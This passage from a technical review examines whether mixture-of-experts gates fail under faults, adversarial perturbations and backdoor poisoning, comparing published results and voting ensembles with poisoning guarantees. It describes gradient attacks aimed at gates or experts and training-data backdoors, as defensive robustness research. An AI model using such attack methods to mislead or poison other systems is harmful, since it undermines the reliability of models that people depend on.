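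In one test on the tank task, a controller that acts randomly replaced the original. An agent could learn this task well without a controller, so a gate that learned to ignore the random one completely should have lost very little. EDGE scored 185, roughly a quarter less than the 240 to 245 or so that most other versions scored. This may be partly because p(s) never reaches zero, so the random controller always has some influence on the training data. This is one of the few direct tests of a value-based gate with a useless expert, and the gate at best reduced the damage.

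No method was best on every task, and the most robust one depended on the kind of fault. When Berthelot and colleagues added noise to the observations or a constant error to the controller's actions after training, only residual learning kept a positive score on the aircraft task. Residual learning has no gate, and its policy adds a limited correction to the controller's action. With no faults, it scored only 3,211, while the other four methods that used the controller all scored above 9,000.

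## Does the gate pick the sounder expert when inputs are under attack?

Sensor noise is usually random, but an attacker can choose it to do the most harm. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that an attacker computes to make a network give a wrong output. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs a classifier still gets right after such changes.

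Input attacks are a hard test for a gate because the gate and the experts usually receive the same perturbed input. An attacker can mislead the selected expert, cause the gate to select an unsuitable one, or do both.

### A driving agent with three filters

In *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025) tested a related defence on a simulated car. At each step, the car can change lane left or right, speed up, slow down or carry on as before. Its policy is a single network that estimates the Q-value of each action. They trained the network for 6,000 episodes without attacks and then left it unchanged.

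The attack is the fast gradient sign method, which replaces the observation s with

s + ε · sign(∇ₛJ)

where J is a loss that measures how badly the policy does. Every number in the observation moves up or down by ε, whichever raises the loss.

The defence passes the attacked observation through three filters. One adds a little random noise. Another is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce clean observations. The third uses principal component analysis, which keeps only the main patterns of variation. The policy then acts on the plain average of the three results:

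(s_noise + s_autoencoder + s_PCA) / 3

The table gives averages over 100 episodes in each of two situations, driving on a highway and merging into traffic.

| Condition | Highway: reward | Highway: collision rate | Merging: reward | Merging: collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 30.63 | 0.03 | 11.93 | 0.01 |
| Attack, no defence | 5.87 | 0.50 | 2.90 | 0.69 |
| Attack, random noise only | 6.57 | 0.25 | 7.85 | 0.39 |
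| Attack, autoencoder only | 6.94 | 0.24 | 7.83 | 0.39 |
| Attack, principal components only | 7.15 | 0.26 | 8.07 | 0.39 |
| Attack, average of all three | 18.38 | 0.09 | 11.49 | 0.02 |

The average did much better than any single filter. Of the reward lost to the attack, it recovered about half on the highway and about 95% when merging.

This system has no learned gate. It averages the outputs of three filters with fixed, equal weights and passes the result to a single policy, so the ensemble combines versions of the observation rather than choices of action. Mohan and colleagues attribute the gain to redundancy, with the other filters compensating when one fails. But an equal average cannot exclude a failed filter, so a third of its error still reaches the policy. The gain may instead come from the filters' errors partly cancelling, as uncorrelated errors do in any average. A test with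 one filter removed or deliberately broken would have shown how much redundancy there was.

The attack was also fairly easy to defend against, because the attacker computes it in a single step and against the policy alone, ignoring the filters. An attacker who knew about the filters could target the whole system. Mohan and colleagues plan to try stronger attacks and weights that depend on the input, which would be closer to a gate. They report no results for the filters on clean observations, so it is unclear whether the defence lowers performance when there is no attack.

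### Robust experts that the gate overlooks

Gates and experts are easier to test separately in classifiers, because every input has a correct label. In *Robust Experts*, Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025) put layers of experts into a standard image network and trained it on small photographs from 100 classes. They used adversarial training, in which the network learns from images perturbed by an attack. Their attack, projected gradient descent, applies the fast gradient sign method's single step repeatedly, in smaller steps.

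After training, the researchers switched off the gate and sent every image to the same expert. On clean images, the gated model did better than any single expert, though the advantage was clear only in the version with 32 experts. Under attack, some single experts were clearly more accurate than the gated model in three of the five versions. The best of them reached a robust accuracy of about 25% in the versions with 4 and 16 experts and about 22% in the version with 32. That was up to 7.5 percentage points better than an ordinary network with adversarial training.

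The gate therefore did not make full use of a more robust expert that was available. These models were trained with a load-balancing loss called the switch loss, but it did not prevent expert collapse, and the gate sent most images to a few experts. Pavlitska and colleagues suggest that these favoured experts became robust because they received most of the adversarial training. This can't be the whole explanation, because the gated model would have been about as robust as those experts if the gate had kept sending them the attacked images. The attack may have diverted images to weaker experts, or the robust experts may not have been the favoured ones.

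The size of the gap is also uncertain, because the paper doesn't say whether the researchers recomputed the attack for each single expert. Perturbations computed against the gated model would be less effective against an expert that the gate seldom uses, so that expert would seem more robust than it is.

Collapse is not a good way to get robustness overall. In nearly all the configurations that Pavlitska and colleagues tried, the full models were more robust with a different balancing loss that encourages an even spread of the gate's average weights.

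Feng, Ma and Dai (2025), in *Backdoor or Manipulation?*, measured the gate's choices directly. Their networks classify the nodes of a graph, such as research papers linked by citations, and the output for each node depends partly on its neighbours. An attacker can add or remove links or insert fake nodes. In several of the attacks, the attacker plants a backdoor in the training data so that a certain pattern later triggers an answer the attacker chose.

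They trained 48 experts with an ordinary gate and counted an expert as robust if a backdoor attack succeeded on it less than 20% of the time. About a fifth met this standard. The gate sent fewer than a fifth of the attacked nodes to robust experts, so it did about as well as choosing at random. Adding a penalty from earlier work that encourages experts to differ produced somewhat more robust experts, but the gate still seldom selected them.

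Ordinary training rewards a gate for choosing experts that fit the training data. An attacker who plants a backdoor adds examples with false labels to that data. The experts that have learned the backdoor fit those labels best, so training rewards the gate for choosing them.

Feng and colleagues changed both the experts and the gate. They first estimated how much each expert's output depends on each neighbour of a node, then penalised pairs of experts that relied on the same neighbours. If the attacker tampers with one neighbour, some experts should then be unaffected. Next they retrained the gate alone, using disagreement among the experts as a sign of an attack. For node v, the disagreement is

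s(v) = Σₙ KL(yₙ(v) ‖ ȳ(v))

where yₙ(v) is expert n's set of class probabilities, ȳ(v) is the average over all experts, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. A node is suspicious if s(v) is more than one standard deviation above the mean.

On ordinary nodes, the gate trains towards the given label. On suspicious nodes, it trains towards the average of the experts' predictions. The software can first adjust this average by multiplying the probability of the originally predicted class by a factor ρ below 1, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1. The adjustment matters when most experts are wrong. Suppose the original prediction is the attacker's class, 80% of the experts are certain of it, and 20% are certain of the correct class. The average gives the correct class a probability of only 0.2. With ρ = 0.2, this rises to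 0.2 / (0.16 + 0.2), or about 0.56, so the gate trains towards the correct class.

The table shows how often one backdoor attack succeeded on four graphs, with each change made separately and together.

| Graph | Neither change | Varied experts, random routing | New gate only | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 79.6% | 72.9% | 75.4% | 0.7% |
| Pubmed | 72.5% | 72.1% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| Flickr | 100% | 70.6% | 100% | 0.0% |
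| OGB-Arxiv | 79.6% | 78.7% | 18.4% | 3.2% |

Varied experts gave little protection here without a gate that could find the robust ones. The new gate alone was enough on Pubmed but did not help on Flickr, presumably because too few of the experts there were robust. The pattern also depends on the attack. Against a different backdoor attack, varied experts with random routing were enough on OGB-Arxiv, where the attack succeeded only 2% of the time.

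These results compare the new gate with random routing, not with the ordinary gate. The gain over the ordinary gate may be similar, because in a separate experiment that gate seemed to do about as well as chance. The two changes together also lowered accuracy on clean nodes by 1 to 7 points on three of the graphs. On Cora, the drop was 0.2 points according to one table in the paper and 4 points according to another.

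The method also did well against attacks on links. With 10% of the links altered, it classified 50.2% of nodes correctly on Flickr and 39.9% on OGB-Arxiv, compared with 38.0% and 34.5% for an ordinary network. On the small Cora graph, however, a simpler method with no experts did better at every attack strength.

Disagreement among experts is an imperfect sign of attack. The threshold is relative, so if the scores followed a normal distribution, the method would flag about one node in six even with no attack. The method also depends on some experts staying sound, because an attack that misleads all of them in the same way (a correlated failure) produces no disagreement to detect.

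### Which part is weaker?

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* that the experts are much more vulnerable than the gate. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had found in *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks* that training has to make both the gate and the experts robust. The papers disagree less than these conclusions suggest, because they measure different things.

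Chen and colleagues used image networks with a gate in many of the layers. Each gate selects one of two portions of its layer, which may overlap, so the gates together determine an image's path through the network. They tested the model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Without adversarial training, its accuracy under attack was 0%. Adversarially training only the gates raised it to 37.6%. An ordinary network the size of a single path reached 47.7% with adversarial training, so robust gates helped a great deal but were not enough to match it.

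The gates counted as robust on an image only if the attack left their choices unchanged in every layer. This table sorts the attacked images by what happened to the gates and to the final prediction. Three of the four figures follow from the reported totals by subtraction.

| | Prediction correct | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No gate changed its choice | 31.7% | 44.5% |
| At least one gate changed its choice | 5.9% | 17.8% |

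The attack succeeded on more than half of the images for which no gate changed its choice, because the experts themselves made errors. The prediction was correct for 42% of these images and 25% of the others. This difference doesn't prove that the changed choices caused the extra errors, since on some images both the gates and the experts may be easier to attack.

When Chen and colleagues then gave the experts adversarial training as well, overall robust accuracy rose but the gates' choices became less stable. The gates had learned to work with the old experts, and gates in later layers receive input that earlier experts have processed. The researchers therefore alternated between updating the gates and updating the experts, keeping the other fixed each time. On CIFAR-10 this gave a robust accuracy of 51.8%, compared with 45.6% when both trained together and 50.1% for a full-size ordinary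 network. Under AutoAttack, a tougher combination of several attacks, the lead over the ordinary network shrank from 1.7 percentage points to 0.4 (45.1% against 44.7%).

Zhang and colleagues studied a simpler arrangement, in which one gate selects among four complete image classifiers. They computed three perturbations δ for each image. One aims at the whole model. Another aims at the experts by finding a δ that spoils

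Σᵢ aᵢ(x) fᵢ(x + δ)

where the gate's weights aᵢ keep their clean values and only the experts' outputs fᵢ respond to the change. The last aims at the gate by spoiling

Σᵢ aᵢ(x + δ) fᵢ(x)

where only the weights respond. In every case they then gave the perturbed image to the gate and the experts alike and checked the final prediction. The results on CIFAR-10, under projected gradient descent, were:

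| Training | Clean accuracy | Attack on the whole model | Attack aimed at experts | Attack aimed at the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.1% | 52.5% | 3.1% | 54.7% |
| Adversarial | 79.1% | 53.7% | 73.9% | 78.9% |
| Adversarial, plus a penalty on the runner-up expert | 77.8% | 69.1% | 75.7% | 72.3% |

The claim that the experts are weaker than the gate rests on the standard model. Zhang and colleagues attribute this weakness to the experts being much more complex networks than the gate. However, the standard model's 52.5% accuracy under attack on the whole model overstates its robustness. An attacker of the whole model can also use the perturbation aimed at the experts, which reduces accuracy to 3.1%, so the model's true robust accuracy is at most 3.1%.

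Hard routing probably accounts for some of the error. The gate's choice changes in jumps, so a gradient-based attack may have no usable gradient for changing it. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the jump with a smooth approximation, the figure fell from 52.5% to 46.0%, still far too high. They recommend judging a model by the lowest of the three robust accuracies.

After adversarial training, however, attacks on the experts lowered performance by about 5 points and attacks on the gate had almost no effect, but an attack on the whole model lowered it by 25 points. Testing each part separately would have missed most of this vulnerability. Zhang and colleagues explain that the perturbation makes the gate select a different expert, which adversarial training of the whole model may have left fragile.

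They therefore trained the stand-in too. Their method adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

loss = CE(F(x + δ), y) + β · KL(f₂(x + δ), f₂(x))

CE is the ordinary classification error of the full model F on the perturbed image, y is the correct label, and f₂ is the expert with the second-highest gate weight. The penalty is small if that expert gives nearly the same output with and without the attack. The paper's appendix gives a version that covers all the experts. Robust accuracy against an attack on the whole model rose by more than 15 points, while accuracy on clean images fell by 1.3 points. On a second image set, TinyImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 50.9% to 56.8%.

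With the runner-up penalty, the gate was slightly easier to attack than the experts on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under attacks on the gate fell from 78.9% to 72.3%. On TinyImageNet, the experts were still much easier to attack, with accuracy at 46.3% under attacks on the experts and 81.3% under attacks on the gate. Which part is weaker therefore depends on the task and how the system was trained. Strengthening the experts can leave the gate more exposed, as Chen and colleagues found with their own design.

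The two papers also measure failure differently. If an attack moves an image from one good expert to another, Chen and colleagues count the gate as having failed, while Zhang and colleagues count it as having succeeded because the prediction is still right. The second measure suits the robustness claim better, since a change of expert matters only if it makes the output worse. But it doesn't isolate the gate, because the experts also receive the perturbed image, and some of the harm from an attack aimed at the gate may come from its effects on them.

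Zhang and colleagues also blended their robust mixture with a standard one, in fixed proportions of 70% and 30%. After joint training, the pair classified 92.3% of clean images correctly, and its lowest accuracy under projected gradient descent attacks was 68.7%. Accuracy fell to 45.6% when AutoAttack targeted the standard mixture, compared with at least 54.4% for the robust mixture alone. No gate chooses between the two mixtures, so the standard one keeps its 30% weight even when it is wrong.

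### When a changed choice does no harm

The idea that a gate can change its choice without doing harm goes back to Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*. They attacked mixture-of-experts image classifiers trained on ImageNet and found that the attacks very often changed which experts the gates selected, but the mixtures were still more robust than ordinary networks that needed the same amount of computation. They took this as a sign that the experts were partly redundant.

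Their theory gives a condition under which this can happen. Take two experts with outputs f₁ and f₂ and a soft gate that gives the first a weight of p. The gate computes its scores by multiplying the input by vectors s₁ and s₂. A small change in the input then affects the combined output through the gate at a rate of

p(1 − p) · (f₁ − f₂) · (s₁ − s₂)

in addition to its effect through the experts themselves. The factor p(1 − p), which also governs how fast a gate with two experts learns, is largest at the gate's boundary, the set of inputs on which both experts get equal weight. Even there, the change does little harm if f₁ and f₂ are nearly equal. With hard routing, the output jumps by the full difference between the experts as soon as the input crosses the boundary, however small the perturbation.

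Puigcerver and colleagues suggest that trained experts often satisfy this condition well enough. But they derived the condition for soft mixing, while their experiments used hard routing. Their mixtures were more robust than comparable networks, though the attacks still did damage. This advantage didn't hold in the models Chen and colleagues tested a year later, where a mixture with ordinary adversarial training was less robust than a much smaller network without experts.

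The condition points to a different kind of protection from the one Feng and colleagues sought. If experts agree near the boundary, a wrong choice by the gate does little harm. Relying on different features makes it more likely that one expert will withstand an attack, but the gate must then select that expert. Designers could try to combine the two by using experts that reach the same good answer on clean inputs from different features, though an attack would still make them disagree, and the result would depend on the gate's choice.

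A walking robot's experts may be hardest to bring into agreement at the terrain boundaries where agreement matters most. On a gentle incline, the flat-ground expert and the slope expert can probably use almost the same gait, so it hardly matters which one the gate selects. At the foot of a staircase, the flat-ground expert swings the leg low while the stairs expert lifts it high. An attacker who makes the gate select the wrong expert there could trip the robot without altering either expert's output.

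### From single images to whole episodes

A wrong action, unlike a misclassified image, changes the inputs that follow, so robust accuracy measured one state at a time is weak evidence of the return. If a policy chooses an acceptable action on 99% of attacked steps and its errors are independent, it has only about a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without an error. Whether one error matters depends on the task. A car that changes lane needlessly can usually change back, but a robot that catches its foot on a stair may fall. The collision rates that Mohan and colleagues report for whole episodes are more informative.

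An early error can also outlast the attack. If the robot stumbles, its unusual posture may cause the gate to keep selecting an unsuitable expert even after the input is accurate again. The attacker can also choose when to act. A perturbation that has no effect while the gate gives one expert 99% of the weight may be enough to change the selection a second later, when two experts are nearly level. Near that boundary, a series of small perturbations could make the gate switch back and forth. Yang and colleagues found that such switching can ruin a task even without an attacker.

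Feng and colleagues' alarm would be difficult to use in reinforcement learning. Two experts may steer to opposite sides of an obstacle and both be right, and specialists often disagree outside the conditions they trained on. Their gate also learned partly from nodes with known correct labels, which a reinforcement-learning agent lacks. An alarm based on the estimated return of each expert's action might work better, but the attacker could distort those estimates too. Penalising the runner-up expert for changing its output is easier to transfer, because it needs only the expert's actions on the clean and perturbed observations. The penalty would have to apply in states where the runner-up can perform the task, since making a bad action stable would not help.

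The separate attacks that Zhang and colleagues devised would also work on a trained reinforcement-learning mixture. A researcher could save a set of states, perturb the observations for ten steps from each one with the attack aimed at the gate, the experts or the whole policy, and then let the episode finish unperturbed. From the same states, each expert could also act alone for those ten steps, under a perturbation recomputed against it, before the gate takes over again. If one expert regularly keeps the robot from falling where the gated policy falls, the gate missed a sounder choice.

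## Is the gate a single point of failure?

A single point of failure is a component whose failure makes the whole system fail even when everything else works. A policy without experts is already a single point of failure, so having one doesn't necessarily count against a mixture. It matters whether the mixture adds a new one, and how often the new one fails compared with the experts.

Every action depends on the gate's weights, and an ordinary mixture has no other component that can choose among the experts. But a gate failure doesn't always make the policy fail, since a wrong choice does little harm when the experts would act alike. The reliability model's 2.9% limit on gate failures is based on the worst case, in which every gate failure makes the policy fail. The limit is looser when the experts' skills overlap, and the policy depends more on its gate as the experts specialise.

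### Shared encoders and fault detectors

The experts often share other parts besides the gate. In the four-legged robot of Turrisi and colleagues, an encoder compresses the observations and passes the result to all the experts. In the standard design they describe for comparison, the gate receives the same result. An encoder fault in that design could mislead the gate and every expert, so no choice of expert would help.

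A shared encoder limits how much a mixture can gain over a single policy, but it doesn't make the mixture less reliable, because a single policy also depends entirely on its early layers. Suppose a single policy fails 5% of the time, as before, and encoder faults account for 2 of those 5 percentage points. With a coverage of 0.6 and a perfect gate, a second expert reduces failures to 3.3% instead of 2.15%, and the break-even failure rate for the gate drops from 2.9% to 1.8%.

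Damage to a shared network can harm some tasks and spare others. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, researchers disabled clusters of units in a network that had learned many tasks, and the tasks that didn't use the affected computation were unharmed. That network had no gate or experts, so the analogy is loose, but an encoder fault might similarly disable some experts and spare others.

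Turrisi and colleagues' robot uses a fault detector instead of a learned gate, but the detector is still a single point of failure. It recognizes only four conditions, so it can't identify any other fault. If it picks the wrong condition, it selects a working expert for a situation that expert wasn't trained on. For example, if it misses the loss of both hind legs, the expert for an intact robot will try to trot.

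The detector also shares its inputs with other parts of the system. Another network estimates the robot's speed, because conventional estimators assume things about foot contact that can be wrong when the robot drags its body. This estimator and the detector receive the same history of sensor readings, and the policy receives many of those readings too. A single stuck joint sensor could therefore corrupt the diagnosis, the speed estimate and the experts' input at the same time.

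### An experiment that damaged the gate

In *A modeling framework for adaptive lifelong learning with transfer and savings* (2020), Tsuda, Tye and colleagues trained a dynamic mixture of experts (DynaMoE) by reinforcement learning and then damaged its gate. They built the network to model the prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain that helps people switch between rules.

Its task was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, which clinicians use to assess patients with damage to this area. Each card shows one to four copies of a symbol, and the player must match it to one of four stacks by shape, colour or number, depending on a hidden rule. A card with one blue triangle goes on the stack marked with one red triangle under the shape or number rule, but on the stack marked with four blue circles under the colour rule. The player learns only whether each placement was correct. After three correct placements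 in a row, the rule changes without warning.

The gate and the three experts are recurrent networks, so they can remember earlier cards. At each step the gate receives the card, the previous action and the previous reward, and picks one expert, which then picks a stack. The reward is +5 for a correct placement and −5 for a wrong one. The agent first learned the three rules one after another, adding an expert for each. According to the notes Tsuda and colleagues published with their code, the gate then trained on a mix of all three rules, with every expert present.

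They then cut connections in the gate and tested the agent for 1,000 episodes without retraining it. They made each type of cut ten times, since the effect could depend on which connections were lost. The table groups the results.

| Damage to the gate | Errors compared with an intact gate | Share of the extra errors that came from keeping to the old rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reward input, action input or both; the gate's output; connections to the units that choose an expert | 1.72 to 10.51 times as many | −1.18% to 1.79% |
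| 50% or 90% of the connections that control what the gate forgets | 1.18 to 1.65 times as many | 9.36% to 10.59% |
| Connections to the unit that estimates value | No significant change | Not applicable |

(A negative share means that errors of this kind became rarer.)

Errors rose most when the gate lost both the previous action and the reward, which left it with no evidence about which rule applied. Any agent would struggle without that information, so the task itself partly explains this result. Damage to the units that choose an expert shows gate failure more clearly, because the experts could still sort the cards but the gate no longer selected them properly.

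Damage to the forgetting mechanism made the gate keep to an old rule more often, somewhat like a gate continuing to choose an expert that has become unsuitable. The value unit helps the gate learn by estimating how much reward to expect, but it plays no part in choosing an expert. The trained agent therefore didn't need it, so not every part of a gate is a single point of failure.

The number of errors also exaggerates the loss of accuracy, because an episode normally continues until the agent gets three cards right in a row. If each placement is correct with probability a, independently of the others, the average number of errors per episode is

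1/a³ − 1

This is about 0.95 at 80% accuracy and 7 at 50%, so an agent whose accuracy fell from 80% to 50% would make about seven times as many errors.

Tsuda and colleagues left all the experts intact, so their experiment can't show whether losing the gate is worse than losing an expert. They also didn't compare the damaged mixture with a damaged single network. The experiment does show that a policy trained by reinforcement learning can fail much more often because of damage to its gate, even when every expert still works.

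A faulty gate can be quicker to repair if the experts still work. After the agent had learned all three rules in sequence, it needed retraining on the first, but only the gate had to change. This took 78% fewer episodes than retraining a single network with the same number of parameters. However, the gate in that test had adapted to other rules and was not damaged. Tsuda and colleagues leave recovery from damage to later work.

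### How an intact gate goes wrong

Even an undamaged gate can choose badly. The adversarial tests showed that an attacker can sometimes cause this, and ordinary inputs can too.

In an unfamiliar state, the gate still has to produce weights that sum to one, and it may strongly favor one expert. Suppose a gate scores each of two experts with a weighted sum of its inputs, then converts the scores to weights with a softmax. If one expert's score is higher by 1, that expert gets 73% of the weight. If the input is ten times as large in the same direction, the lead grows to 10 and the expert gets more than 99.99%. Such a gate can therefore favor one expert more strongly as the state gets further from its training data.

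Mars (2026), in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, separates two cases. In the first, no expert suits the input, and the gate picks the least unsuitable one. Mars calls this a coverage-induced failure, where "coverage" means the range of inputs the experts can handle, not the chance of diverting from a failed expert. In the second, a suitable expert exists, but the gate picks the wrong one because the input superficially resembles that expert's domain. Only the second case is a gate failure in the sense used here.

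Mars gives the example of a question about how a net handles a sudden increase in load. If the question is about fishing, words such as "net" and "load" could still lead a language model's gate to select an expert on computer networks, which would answer fluently about the wrong subject with no sign of uncertainty. A staircase under deep snow might look like a slope to a walking robot, and the gate could confidently select the slope expert even though the stairs expert was available.

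Mars argues by analogy with research on human experts, who can be overconfident in fields that resemble their own. The paper reports no new measurements and describes its examples of failing gates as theoretical. The mechanism is plausible, but the paper gives no evidence of how often it occurs. In reinforcement learning, the closest figure is from Yang and colleagues, who attributed 18% of a sample of failed episodes to choosing the wrong expert.

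Mars proposes running several experts and treating disagreement among them as a warning. But the paper also states that disagreement is informative only when the gate gives those experts similar scores, and that in a typical misrouting the gate confidently selects a single expert. The warning would therefore be least useful for typical misroutings. A further proposal is a separate module that recognises inputs no expert can handle, but the system would then depend on that module too.

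Rapid switching can cause a failure even if each expert would succeed alone. Suppose the robot has two errors to correct, x and y. Under expert A, each step changes them to

x′ = 0.5x + 1.5y and y′ = 0.5y

and under expert B to

x′ = 0.5x and y′ = 1.5x + 0.5y

If both errors start at 1, either expert alone reduces both to about 0.03 or less within ten steps. If the gate alternates between A and B, the errors grow to about 54 and 180. Each expert temporarily increases one error while removing the other, and the gate switches before that expert has finished.

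Averaging the two experts' commands doesn't solve the problem in this example. With equal weights, both errors grow by 25% per step, and they shrink only if one expert has more than about 87% of the weight. The gate has to stay with one expert long enough to bring the errors down. The fixed weights in *Robust Exploration in Directed Controller Synthesis via Reinforcement Learning with Soft Mixture-of-Experts* prevent switching, but they also prevent the gate from correcting a bad first choice.

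### Soft mixing and hard routing

The same gate error affects soft mixing and hard routing differently. Suppose the right expert sends a motor the command 1 and the wrong expert sends −1. The table compares soft mixing, which averages the experts' commands, with hard routing, which uses only the top-ranked expert's command.

| Weight on the right expert | Command under soft mixing | Command under hard routing |
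|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.4 | −0.2 | −1 |
| 0.1 | −0.8 | −1 |

With hard routing, an error in the gate's weights has no effect until it changes the ranking of the experts, and then the command is completely wrong. With soft mixing, every error in the weights changes the command, but the worst command is less extreme. Which is safer depends on the robot, because a leg that swings at a fifth of the right speed may trip it as surely as one that swings backwards.

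*Robust Exploration in Directed Controller Synthesis via Reinforcement Learning with Soft Mixture-of-Experts* argues that hard selection is brittle when a wrong choice is irreversible, and that mixing provides a safety net because the other experts can keep a good action available. The paper reports no results for hard selection.

This protection also has limits, because an unsuitable expert can decide the action even when suitable experts have most of the weight. That system adds up the experts' weighted probabilities for each action and takes the action with the highest total. Suppose the gate gives a weight of 0.4 to an unsuitable expert that is certain of a bad action. The suitable experts share the other 0.6, and each gives the right action a probability of 0.6. The system then takes the bad action, because its total is 0.4 and the right action's total is 0.36.

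Hard routing can also make a gate's mistakes harder to correct, because the scores of unselected experts get no direct training signal. The equations for language models in *Router Drift Control* imply that the signals for the selected experts' scores sum to zero. If the gate selects two experts and neither is right, training can still lower the worse one's score until an excluded expert overtakes it. If the gate selects only one expert, that expert's signal is zero, so training on that input can't correct the choice. Training on other inputs still can, because the gate uses the same parameters for all inputs.

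### Is a gate easier to test?

A defender of mixtures can reply that every system has some part it can't do without, and that a gate is a good choice for that part because it is smaller and easier to test than the experts, which is true of some gates.

In DynaMoE, the gate has 98 units and each expert has 19, which gives the gate about 87% of the parameters. This figure comes from counting the connections and assuming five input numbers per step, which reproduces the published total of 47,145 parameters exactly. Choosing the right expert was the harder part of that task, because the gate had to infer the hidden rule.

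At the other extreme, the gate can be a short formula. *Value signals guide abstraction during learning* describes a mixture in which expert j has the weight

gⱼ = exp(−eⱼ/ν) / Σₖ exp(−eₖ/ν)

where eⱼ is a running average of the squared error in its reward predictions and ν sets how sharply the weights respond. After each trial, eⱼ becomes

γeⱼ + (1 − γ)(outcome − Qⱼ)²

where the outcome is 1 for a reward and 0 otherwise, and γ here sets how slowly old errors fade. With γ = 0.9 and ν = 0.2, suppose two experts have both predicted perfectly, and one then starts to be wrong by 1 on every trial. After five such errors its weight has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.11.

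A designer can work out both this behaviour and its weakness by hand. The formula measures how well an expert predicts rewards, not how well it acts. If an expert predicts no reward from a bad action and gets none, its prediction is perfect and it loses no weight.

A small gate may also be unable to detect the information it needs. One of the gates that Pavlitska and colleagues used in image classifiers averages each channel of processed image features over the whole image before applying its learned weights, so it can't take account of where a feature appears. If a robot's gate averaged a map of ground heights in this way, it couldn't distinguish a ramp from a staircase with the same average height. Tests would reveal the problem, but fixing it would require a different gate.

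Testing also requires a correct answer for each state. The simulator provides this for a fault detector. For a learned gate, the researcher has to find out which experts would have succeeded, for example by restarting from saved states as in the tests proposed earlier. The experts must then stay unchanged, because retraining one can make the gate's correct choice wrong.

If these conditions hold, a simulator can easily run enough tests. About 100 independent test situations without a gate failure would show with 95% confidence that the gate fails less than 2.9% of the time. About 500 would be enough for the stricter limit of 0.6%, which applied when each expert fails 1% of the time. But the situations have to be a fair sample of those the robot will meet. For example, tests in a simulator without snow can't show that the gate mistakes a snowy staircase for a slope.

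### Several gates

Designers could also make the gate itself redundant. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Routers*, did this for language models, explicitly borrowing the idea from fault-tolerant engineering. Several sub-routers each assign weights to the experts, and a main router assigns weights to the sub-routers:

F(x) = Σᵢ Rᵢ(x) rᵢ(x)

Here rᵢ(x) is the set of expert weights from sub-router i, and Rᵢ(x) is the main router's weight for that sub-router, rescaled so that the weights across sub-routers sum to one. The model then uses the experts with the highest combined weights.

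They added this mechanism to two existing methods for fine-tuning Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and measured accuracy on six tests of language and reasoning. With two sub-routers, average accuracy rose from 84.31% to 85.34% for the first method and from 84.59% to 85.57% for the second. For the second method, three sub-routers gave 85.20% and four gave 84.67%, almost no improvement over the original 84.59%.

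Even the gain from two sub-routers is uncertain. More than three quarters of the second method's improvement came from two of the six tests, with about 12 more correct answers out of 500 on one and 6 more out of 277 on the other. Each score is also the best of three training lengths.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues measured accuracy, training time, training loss and how evenly the model used its experts. They didn't disable or corrupt a router, so the results don't show whether the other routers would compensate for a failed one. The lower training loss, which they take as a sign of fewer wrong assignments, could have other causes, such as the extra parameters.

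The reliability formula that they cite doesn't describe their mechanism well. It gives the reliability of n redundant components as

1 − (1 − R)ⁿ

where R is the reliability of each one. This assumes that they fail independently and that a single working component is enough. Two gates that each choose correctly 97% of the time would then be 99.9% reliable. But if the two disagree, something has to determine which one is right, and a weighted sum can't do that.

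Suppose one of two sub-routers with equal weights is stuck and gives all its weight to the wrong expert. That expert then gets at least half of the combined weight, so the right expert cannot win, however good the other sub-router is. With three sub-routers, the two working ones can outweigh the stuck one only if they give the right expert more than 75% of their weight on average. The most accurate version had two sub-routers, so it would be the least able to tolerate this kind of failure.

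The main router could give a stuck sub-router less weight, but after training it has no direct way to detect the fault, because it computes its weights from the model's input and doesn't receive the sub-routers' outputs. A load-balancing loss also trains it to keep using all the sub-routers. Every decision passes through the main router, which has no backup.

Redundant gates need a component to combine their choices. If that component is learned, it needs the same scrutiny as the original gate. A fixed rule, such as using the expert that at least two of three gates choose, is simple enough to check completely. It would protect against one stuck gate, but three gates trained on the same data could all misclassify the snowy staircase as a slope.

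## When does a fixed vote or a simple fallback protect better than a learned gate?

A voting ensemble has no gate to fail, and it works without identifying which member has failed. With a monitored fallback, designers assume the whole learned policy is untrustworthy and keep a simple controller ready to take over. Both methods can come with guarantees that a learned gate lacks, but each guarantee covers only some failures, and both methods reduce performance or require more computation.

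### A vote with a guarantee

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves how much tampering with training data a vote among policies can withstand. It studies offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from recorded episodes, called trajectories, instead of by acting. An attacker who can add, remove or replace trajectories may teach the agent a harmful action.

The method splits the trajectories into separate parts, for example 50. Each trajectory's part depends only on its own content, so adding or removing one trajectory doesn't move the others. For Atari games, the software adds up all the pixel values in the recording, divides by 50 and uses the remainder to choose the part. A standard algorithm then trains one policy on each part. At each step of a game, the 50 policies vote and the agent takes the action with the most votes. If actions tie, the agent takes the one that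 comes first in a fixed order.

Adding or removing one trajectory can change only the policy trained on that part, provided that training on the same data always gives the same policy. K such changes can therefore alter at most K policies. In the worst case, all K had voted for the winning action and now vote for the runner-up. If the winner had n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the action stays the same as long as

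n₁ − K > n₂ + K, or n₁ − n₂ > 2K

Suppose the policies vote 32 to 14, with 4 votes for other actions. The margin is 18, so the action is safe for K up to 8, since eight changes would at worst leave the vote at 24 to 22. Nine changes could produce a tie, which the original action wins only if the fixed order favours it. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, because the old and new recordings may belong to different parts, so K = 8 covers four replacements.

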